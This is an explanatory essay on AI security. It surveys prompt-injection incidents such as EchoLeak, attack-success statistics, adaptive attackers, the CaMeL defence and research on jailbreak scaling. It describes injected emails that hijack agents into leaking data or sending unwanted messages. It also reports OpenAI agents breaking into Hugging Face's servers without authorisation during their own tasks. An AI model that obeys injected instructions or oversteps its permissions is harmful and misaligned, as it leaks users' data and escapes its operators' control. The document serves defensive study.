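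Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to install anything. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no use of the flaw against customers. On a standard 0-to-10 severity scale, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

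EchoLeak got past three separate defences. Layers like these work well against attacks sent blindly, but less well against researchers who can study one layer at a time, because they have to find a way past each layer only once.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, Microsoft's Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack, an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Within a year of the fix, Aim Security had found EchoLeak, which needed no click.

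Other companies' products have had the same problem. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with invisible text could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private information from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own records. OpenAI fixed the flaw within about two months of the researchers reporting it, and there is no public evidence that attackers exploited it.

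### 1.8 million attacks

EchoLeak is one flaw in one product, so a public competition held by Gray Swan and UK AISI in March and April 2025 gives a better idea of how common such weaknesses were. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The agents used simulated tools in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office or an online shop.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour the organisers chose.

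Participants could attack an agent directly in chat, as a malicious user would, or hide instructions in material it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and hidden ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers had done more to protect agents from malicious users than from hidden instructions.

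The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour raised this to close to 100% for most models. An attack that beat a more robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, so an attacker could often reuse it.

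### One attempt and fifteen

Models have become much more resistant to these attacks since then. Gray Swan has turned attacks from its later competitions into a test that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their system cards. The test estimates the chance that at least one attack works within a given number of attempts.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's attacks had an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

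These results don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. Anthropic's card lists Sol's rate as 20.0% instead of 27.0%, so the two companies' versions of the test must differ, perhaps in the choice of attacks or the model settings. Within each card, though, the newer model does much better than the older one.

In OpenAI's own test of single attempts, hidden instructions succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% against Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so a different attacker might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

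Prompt injections that rarely succeed on the first attempt can succeed often when attackers keep trying. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within a hundred would have been about 99%. The observed 63% suggests that Opus 4.5 resisted almost everything in some situations and was fairly easy to hijack in others.

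An attack's chance of success also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without the safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

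Anthropic reports better results in browsers. Its additional safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible solution. The result is impressive, but Anthropic chose the scenarios and the attacker, and by the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar ones.

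### Attackers who learn from each reply

Gray Swan's test of Astra used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks, so its "15 attempts" were 15 prepared attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested an attacker that could adjust. In each of 21 scenarios, a language model wrote an attack, read the target's reply and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The target had no memory of earlier rounds, like an assistant that receives a new email from a stranger.

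*BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a similar test for agents that browse the web. It began with existing injections and allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

| Benchmark | Target | First attempt | After adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |
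| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The original injections don't even rank the models correctly. Attackers who adapted broke Kimi K2 about three times as often as Sonnet 5, although Kimi K2 looks safer when only the original injections are counted.

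More attempts would raise an attacker's success rate even if it learned nothing from them, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker with the same number of attempts but no history won none. The success rate was still rising when the contests stopped at 15 rounds.

When replayed, winning sequences of messages worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. Attackers who practise on their own copy of the victim's assistant are therefore much more likely to succeed than those who practise on a different model.

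The three models failed in different ways. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a password and then revealed it while explaining a technical point. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score. Jain and colleagues tried adding a paragraph that instructed the models to follow the original task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this reduced successful attacks from 41% to 26%. It stopped the forged score change every time but had no effect on the password leak.

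These agents had no real tools. An attack counted as a success if the model's output contained a secret or a forbidden decision, so the rates don't show how often real damage would follow. *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from those that change something in an application. Attackers got Sonnet 5 to change something in an application in 7.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 28.5%. They changed the agents' answers much more often.

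Newer models can still fail against a persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models in November and found Google's Gemini 4 Argon the most robust. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. Gemini 4 Argon was also the strongest attacker, so a more capable model can strengthen both attack and defense.

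### Can anyone solve it completely?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the same month, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that there is a good chance it will never be properly mitigated in the way that SQL injection was.

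They differ more on what to do about it. OpenAI mainly wants to find attacks before criminals do. It trained an automated attacker to target Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, and let the attacker test each injection in a simulator. One injected email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. Because only OpenAI can see its models' private reasoning, it hopes to keep finding weaknesses before outsiders do.

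David C puts more weight on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. He recommends fixed rules outside the model, and approves of the principle that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to private files. He says that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

The two approaches are compatible, and OpenAI itself advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to check its requests for confirmation. Training lets a company keep a general-purpose agent if it accepts some failures, but strict limits remove some of the tasks that people want an agent for.

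Results in 2026 have strengthened OpenAI's case that training helps. Willison (2026) wrote in June that training appears to make attacks much harder, after a challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He still advised against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. In September, OpenAI called Astra its most robust model so far, but did not say that it had solved the problem.

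### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, relies on the system's design instead of the model's ability to spot an attack, unlike the broken defences that depended on markers, filters or training. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send her accountant the total from the plumber's latest invoice, but someone has hidden an instruction in the plumber's email telling the assistant to forward her whole inbox to a stranger.

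1. **Plan.** One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the plumber's latest email, extract the total, look up the accountant's address in the contacts, and send the total there. This model never sees the email, so the hidden order can't change the plan.
2. **Read.** Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. To extract the total, it gives the email to a second model that has no tools and can only return the missing value. If that model follows the hidden order, it still can't forward anything.
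3. **Track.** The interpreter labels each value with its source. The total came from the plumber's email, and the accountant's address came from the user's contacts. Anything calculated from the total keeps the total's label.
4. **Check.** Before the message goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with rules written in advance. One rule might allow the assistant to send information from the inbox only to people in the user's contacts. The accountant passes, so the interpreter sends the total.

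Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the total to whatever address the email gave. The attacker could supply his own address, but its label would show that it came from untrusted text, so the interpreter could block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

The rules are ordinary code, so the interpreter applies them however the email is worded. If the interpreter works correctly, an injected instruction can't add a step to the plan or send a value where the rules forbid it. This is a stronger kind of assurance than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

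*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a *sandbox*, which limits the systems a program can reach. If a sandbox allows email, a hijacked assistant can still put private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one message and block another, depending on where their contents came from.

The guarantee doesn't cover false information. If the attacker changes the total on the invoice, the assistant will send the wrong number to the accountant. If the user asks for a summary, the attacker can make it misleading without adding any steps.

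It also depends on good rules. Rules that are too loose allow leaks, and rules that are too strict interrupt users so often that they may start approving requests without reading them. The rules also have to cover every way data can leave the system. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, so rules that covered only outgoing email would not have stopped it.

CaMeL's programs use a restricted version of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to analyse a program in advance and give strong guarantees about where information goes. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

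CaMeL's main drawback is that it can't easily handle tasks in which an email determines the next step. Designs like this may give companies the most security in routine work, where they don't need the flexibility that makes general-purpose agents attractive.

### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also cause damage when nobody has tampered with what it reads. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. Telling the models when to ask for the user's approval reduced the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

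OpenAI agents also acted without permission when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. OpenAI says the incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The company then introduced stricter controls on training and testing, and paused internal work with Astra-based models that didn't yet meet its new safeguards.

These agents took the unauthorised actions while working on tasks that their own developers had set, without being hijacked by an outsider, so a filter for malicious emails wouldn't have stopped them. CaMeL's separation of plan and data wouldn't have been enough either, because its designers assume that the model writing the plan is trustworthy. Strict limits on network access and permissions help against both failures, since they apply whether an agent's harmful action comes from a stranger's instruction or from its own attempt to finish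 a task.

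## Whether defence research can keep ahead of attackers

Ng predicts that research will keep making AI safer. Some defences have improved a lot, but that supports the prediction only if there is reason to expect defences to keep improving, and to do so faster than attacks.

### Learning by repair

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, expects AI to become safe the way long-haul passenger jets did. Engineers made jets safe through decades of careful design and refinement, and nobody could have worked out how to do it in 1925, because the turbojet didn't exist yet.

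The history of Anthropic's classifiers fits this picture fairly well, since the later designs fixed weaknesses that testers had found in the first.

Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak draws a less comforting lesson from aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. The rate halved every seven and a half years on average, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Airlines can also measure safety by counting safe landings, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as it has uses.

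Aircraft engineers have another advantage over people who defend AI systems, because the hazards they design for, such as bad weather, usually don't adapt to a better design, while an attacker studies a fix and looks for a way around it.

Fixing flaws after they cause failures also works only if people notice the failures and survive them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio points out that legislators keep patching laws as companies find loopholes, and doubts that they would get many chances to do so with an AI smarter than the best lawyers. He is writing about systems much more capable than today's, but the point also applies to misuse. A company can learn from a jailbreak that produces a phishing email, but if a jailbreak helped someone release a virus, the lesson would come too late to prevent the harm.

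### Models that developers can inspect and retrain

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more control over a model than anyone has over a person, because they can read every parameter, run the same situation thousands of times, and retrain the model if they dislike the result. In their view, jailbreaks also suggest that models are easy to steer, rather than that they have bad aims of their own, because a jailbreak is a user steering a model successfully.

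This is a good reply to someone who thinks a jailbroken chatbot is rebelling. It is less helpful against misuse, where the problem is that the wrong person controls the model. A model that obeys everyone is easy to control, which also makes it easy to abuse. The reply also doesn't cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since no user had directed them to do so.

Access to a model's internals has still helped defenders. Anthropic's classifier that uses the least compute reads the model's activations, which an outside attacker can't see. But with an open-weight model, the attacker has the same access as the developer and can use it to remove the model's refusals.

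### The attacker's advantages

A defender usually has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. Let L(d, a) be the harm when the defender uses defence d and the attacker uses attack a. The defender wants L to be small and the attacker wants it to be large. It is always true that

min_d max_a L(d, a) ≥ max_a min_d L(d, a)

The defender chooses first and the attacker responds on the left, and the order is reversed on the right. Moving second never hurts and often helps. If a building has two doors and one guard, a burglar who can see where the guard is standing will use the other door.

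The inequality describes a single round of attack and defence, though, and companies that host their own models can keep responding. When an attack works, they can change the classifier and make the attacker start again. Besides refusing requests, they can also look for attackers. Barak argues that detection reverses the usual advantage, because an attacker has to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection on every query.

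Detecting harmful queries is a much better defence against people who develop attacks than against people who reuse them, because developing an attack takes more queries. If each harmful query has an independent 1% chance of alerting an investigator, someone who needs 500 queries to develop a jailbreak has a 0.7% chance of escaping notice. Someone who has bought a finished jailbreak and needs only 50 answers has a 61% chance.

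Even if defenders are making progress, it may be hard to tell. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is less clearly defined for language models than it was for image classifiers, and harder to achieve and evaluate. Researchers can check whether an image label is right, but nobody has a comparable test for when an answer about chemistry is detailed enough to be harmful.

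Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers on that paper, had already said of the whole field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". This is an exaggeration, given how much adversarial training has improved image classifiers. But the criticism of measurement seems right. Researchers have tried to improve measurement by using expert hours, dollars per jailbreak and success within 15 attempts, but these metrics still don't allow reliable comparisons from year to year.

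### Automation on both sides

AI can now do much of the searching for weaknesses, which should help developers. Before release, they can run an automated attacker with full access to the model and train on whatever it finds. OpenAI did this on a very large scale for GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks afterwards. Attackers can automate too. The *Claudini* agent, for example, combined published attack methods into better ones.

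Whether attackers or defenders benefit more may depend on who has the better model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other. They first retrained 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that these models would agree to attack. The attackers then used four methods modelled on those of human jailbreakers, such as rewriting a request after each refusal, with up to 25 attempts per request.

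More capable models were better attackers and, mostly, harder targets. For a given target, the success rate roughly followed an S-shaped curve,

success rate ≈ σ(k × gap + b)

where σ is the function that Anthropic's probe uses to turn a number into a probability. The gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, measured from scores on a general-knowledge test, while k and b are constants fitted to each target. Success fell rapidly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

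A company releasing a new leading model will often have a stronger automated attacker than anyone outside, which is encouraging for defence. This advantage shrinks as better open-weight models appear, so a model that was safe from automated attack at launch can become vulnerable without changing. Some early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can keep a model safe for longer.

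Panfilov and colleagues also predicted that human attackers would become less effective, because people's abilities stay roughly fixed while models improve. That hasn't happened yet for the best human attackers, since UK AISI's team was still finding jailbreaks within hours in 2026. The study's attackers were models imitating common human tricks, whereas a real expert can invent new tricks and use AI tools.

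### Whether robustness comes free with capability

Early research on image classifiers suggested that smarter models are not automatically more robust, so security may not improve unless people work on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called robustness "orthogonal to performance", because programs that beat people at recognising ordinary pictures could be reduced to guessing by slight changes to the pictures.

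Results for language models are similar, with some qualifications. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) attacked ten leading models over several messages and found no significant relationship between a model's size and its resistance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions without the user noticing. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

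Models with higher scores on the GPQA science questions were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The squared correlation, about 0.10, is almost the same as the R² that UK AISI reported from a Gray Swan competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

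Capability seemed to matter more among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. A plausible explanation is that more capable models learn more from the same safety training. If so, greater capability would do little for a company that skipped that training.

Further training can also undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked a small open model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. One of their attacks applies a randomly chosen ready-made disguise to each request, with ten tries:

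| Stage of training | Requests that succeeded within ten tries |
|---|---|
| Before any training as an assistant | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 50% |
| After training on preferred answers | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% |

The finished model was nearly as easy to break as the one with no assistant training. Even safety training had mixed effects. An attacker that rewrote its prompts succeeded 75% of the time against a safety-trained version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, compared with 98% against the ordinary version. But an attack that followed the gradient succeeded more often against the safety-trained version (67% compared with 36%).

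### How the costs of attack and defence scale

Defenders might still win eventually if each extra dollar they spent forced attackers to spend more than a dollar. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large public attempt to measure this. Most of the researchers worked at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that later ran the leaderboard of flagship models.

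The experiments used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with sizes from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, where it is obvious whether an attack has worked. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of a text and improved them one at a time using the model's gradients.

Making a model larger did not, by itself, reliably protect it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

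Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacks from the pool and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to reach the same robustness.

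The researchers then asked how much computing an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. A simple way to write the relationship is

A = c × D^s

where D is the computing spent on adversarial training, A is the computing the attacker needs and c is a constant. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, and the two sides stay level. For every model size in the study, s was below 1. If it were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend a hundred times as much to make the attack ten times as expensive.

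The trend across model sizes was more favourable to the defender. Larger models started from a better position, and if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility that depends on extending their curves well beyond the data.

The comparison also understates the defender's position, because a developer runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in this study had to run a new search for every text. A reusable jailbreak would remove that advantage.

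Moving the attack exposed a more serious problem. Models trained against ten bad tokens at the end of a text resisted bad tokens near the end fairly well, especially the larger models, but none reliably resisted them at the beginning. The training had taught the models to resist a particular kind of attack in roughly one place, much as KataGo learned to resist the attacks its developers had shown it.

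These were small models with a single defence, and commercial systems now add classifiers and account bans. *Risk Under Pressure* is a more recent test, though also on small models. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters meant the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing, but an attack with ready-made disguises needed only 2.8 times as much. Much of the 20-fold increase probably arises because each query takes far more computing on a model with 14 times as many parameters, and not because the attacker has to search for longer.

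An attacker can choose the method that needs the fewest resources, so the 2.8 matters more than the 20. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that defenders should raise this minimum until realistic attackers give up. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers by the same standard.

### More time to think

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust to attacks. They used two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks.

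In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked passage. The attacker filled that passage with worked examples that all gave a wrong answer, such as 42. Longer passages made the attack more successful, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning had the same effect in most settings when the model read a web page containing hidden instructions.

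Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried prompts from the other levels on each one:

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
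| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes at each level, that difference is roughly twice the expected statistical error, so it is probably real. The differences among the middle three levels are not meaningful.

Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is useful, but it would hardly slow a determined one. Extra reasoning also generally makes a model better at ordinary work, which is an unusual advantage for a defence. Adversarial training, for example, made image classifiers worse at their ordinary work.

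The largest exception was requests for harmful information. An automated attacker reworded these to remove any sign of bad intent, for example by asking for an educational comparison, and succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this to the grading, since an answer to the reworded question might not break any rule. That may be true, but much real misuse relies on the same ambiguity, and a model can't work out what a user plans to do with an answer by reasoning longer if the question gives no clue.

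Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found that a "think less" prompt shortened the reasoning and made o1-mini in particular easier to fool, though a company could monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When one model, QwQ-32B, reasoned for 16,000 tokens instead of 100, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Harmful requests were again the exception. If an attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the model less secure, because each additional token was another chance to write down a secret or something dangerous. Developers can avoid some of this risk by hiding the reasoning, but not if the model can send emails or run software while it reasons.

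Later studies help explain when extra reasoning protects models from attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps most in models that training has already made fairly robust. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that with more reasoning, one attack on an OpenAI open-weight model went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. Another model stayed almost completely vulnerable at every reasoning setting, and it hardly reasoned for longer when told to.

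*Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, and then varied how much Terra reasoned. More reasoning reduced the attacker's success only slightly. Extra reasoning was therefore still a useful addition to other defences in 2026, but attack success did not fall towards zero, as the arithmetic tests had suggested it might.

### Two precedents from software

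In software security, a redesign largely solved the problem of SQL injection. Many developers first tried to filter out dangerous characters, but attackers found other ways to write them. Parameterised queries, database commands with a separate slot for data, worked much better.

SQL injection flaws still appear where programmers don't use parameterised queries. In 2023 a criminal group used one in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. But a developer who uses these queries properly doesn't have to predict what an attacker will type.

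Prompt injection looks similar, and CaMeL is designed to restore the separation between instructions and data. But the comparison fails inside the model, which has no separate slot for data, and for tasks in which the assistant has to act on what an email says. It hardly applies to jailbreaks, because those instructions come from the user, who is supposed to give them.

Memory errors are a less encouraging precedent. In languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data. An attacker who controls what it writes may be able to take over the computer. The Morris worm spread across the early internet this way in 1988. After three decades of patches and added protections, Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were still memory errors.

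Safer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by checking how a program uses memory. Google began writing much of Android's new code in these languages, and reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It didn't have to rewrite all the old code, because years of use and repair had already removed many of its flaws.

Those decades of patching made a reliable attack on an up-to-date phone so difficult that brokers offered millions of dollars for one. The moderate version of Ng's claim predicts this kind of progress, in which attacks remain possible but few people can afford them.

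There are two reasons to expect less progress with AI than with ordinary software. First, a programming language can rule out memory errors because they have an exact definition, but nobody has an exact definition of harmful help. Second, old code tends to get safer as people fix it, but developers retrain AI models, and a new version can lose some of the last one's robustness. This may have happened with Claude Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. A company can still keep and improve the classifiers around a model when it replaces the model, much as it can with ordinary software.

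### Dearer attacks and rising harm

Even if attacks keep getting more expensive, the total harm can grow. Suppose that N people try to misuse a model, a share s of them succeed, and each success causes harm h on average. The expected harm is

H = N × s × h

Better safeguards mainly reduce s. The number of people trying tends to rise as more people use the model, and the harm per success can rise as the model becomes more capable. All the numbers in this example are invented:

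| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful jailbreak | $100 | $1,000 |
| Users | 100 million | 400 million |
| Users who attempt serious misuse (1 in 100,000) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them who succeed | 20% | 4% |
| Successful misusers | 200 | 160 |
| Average harm per success | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm | $2 million | $16 million |

By most measures of security, the model in this example has improved. A jailbreak costs ten times as much, an attacker is one-fifth as likely to succeed, and fewer people succeed in total even though there are more users. But expected harm is eight times as high, because each success does ten times as much damage. To keep expected harm at $2 million, the developer would have had to cut the success rate to 0.5%.

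Different assumptions can reverse the result. If the number of users had stayed the same and the harm per success had only doubled, expected harm would have fallen by 60%. The example shows only that a rising cost of attack doesn't guarantee less harm.

Some evidence supports the assumption that successful attacks can become more harmful. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so a successful attacker gets a model that is more capable to begin with and keeps more of that capability. Larger rewards may also persuade more people to attempt attacks, even if the attacks are harder to carry out.

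However, harm per success (h) can fall even while the model gets better at hacking. If software companies use the same AI to fix their flaws first, a jailbroken model will find less to exploit. Defending first is harder in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update.
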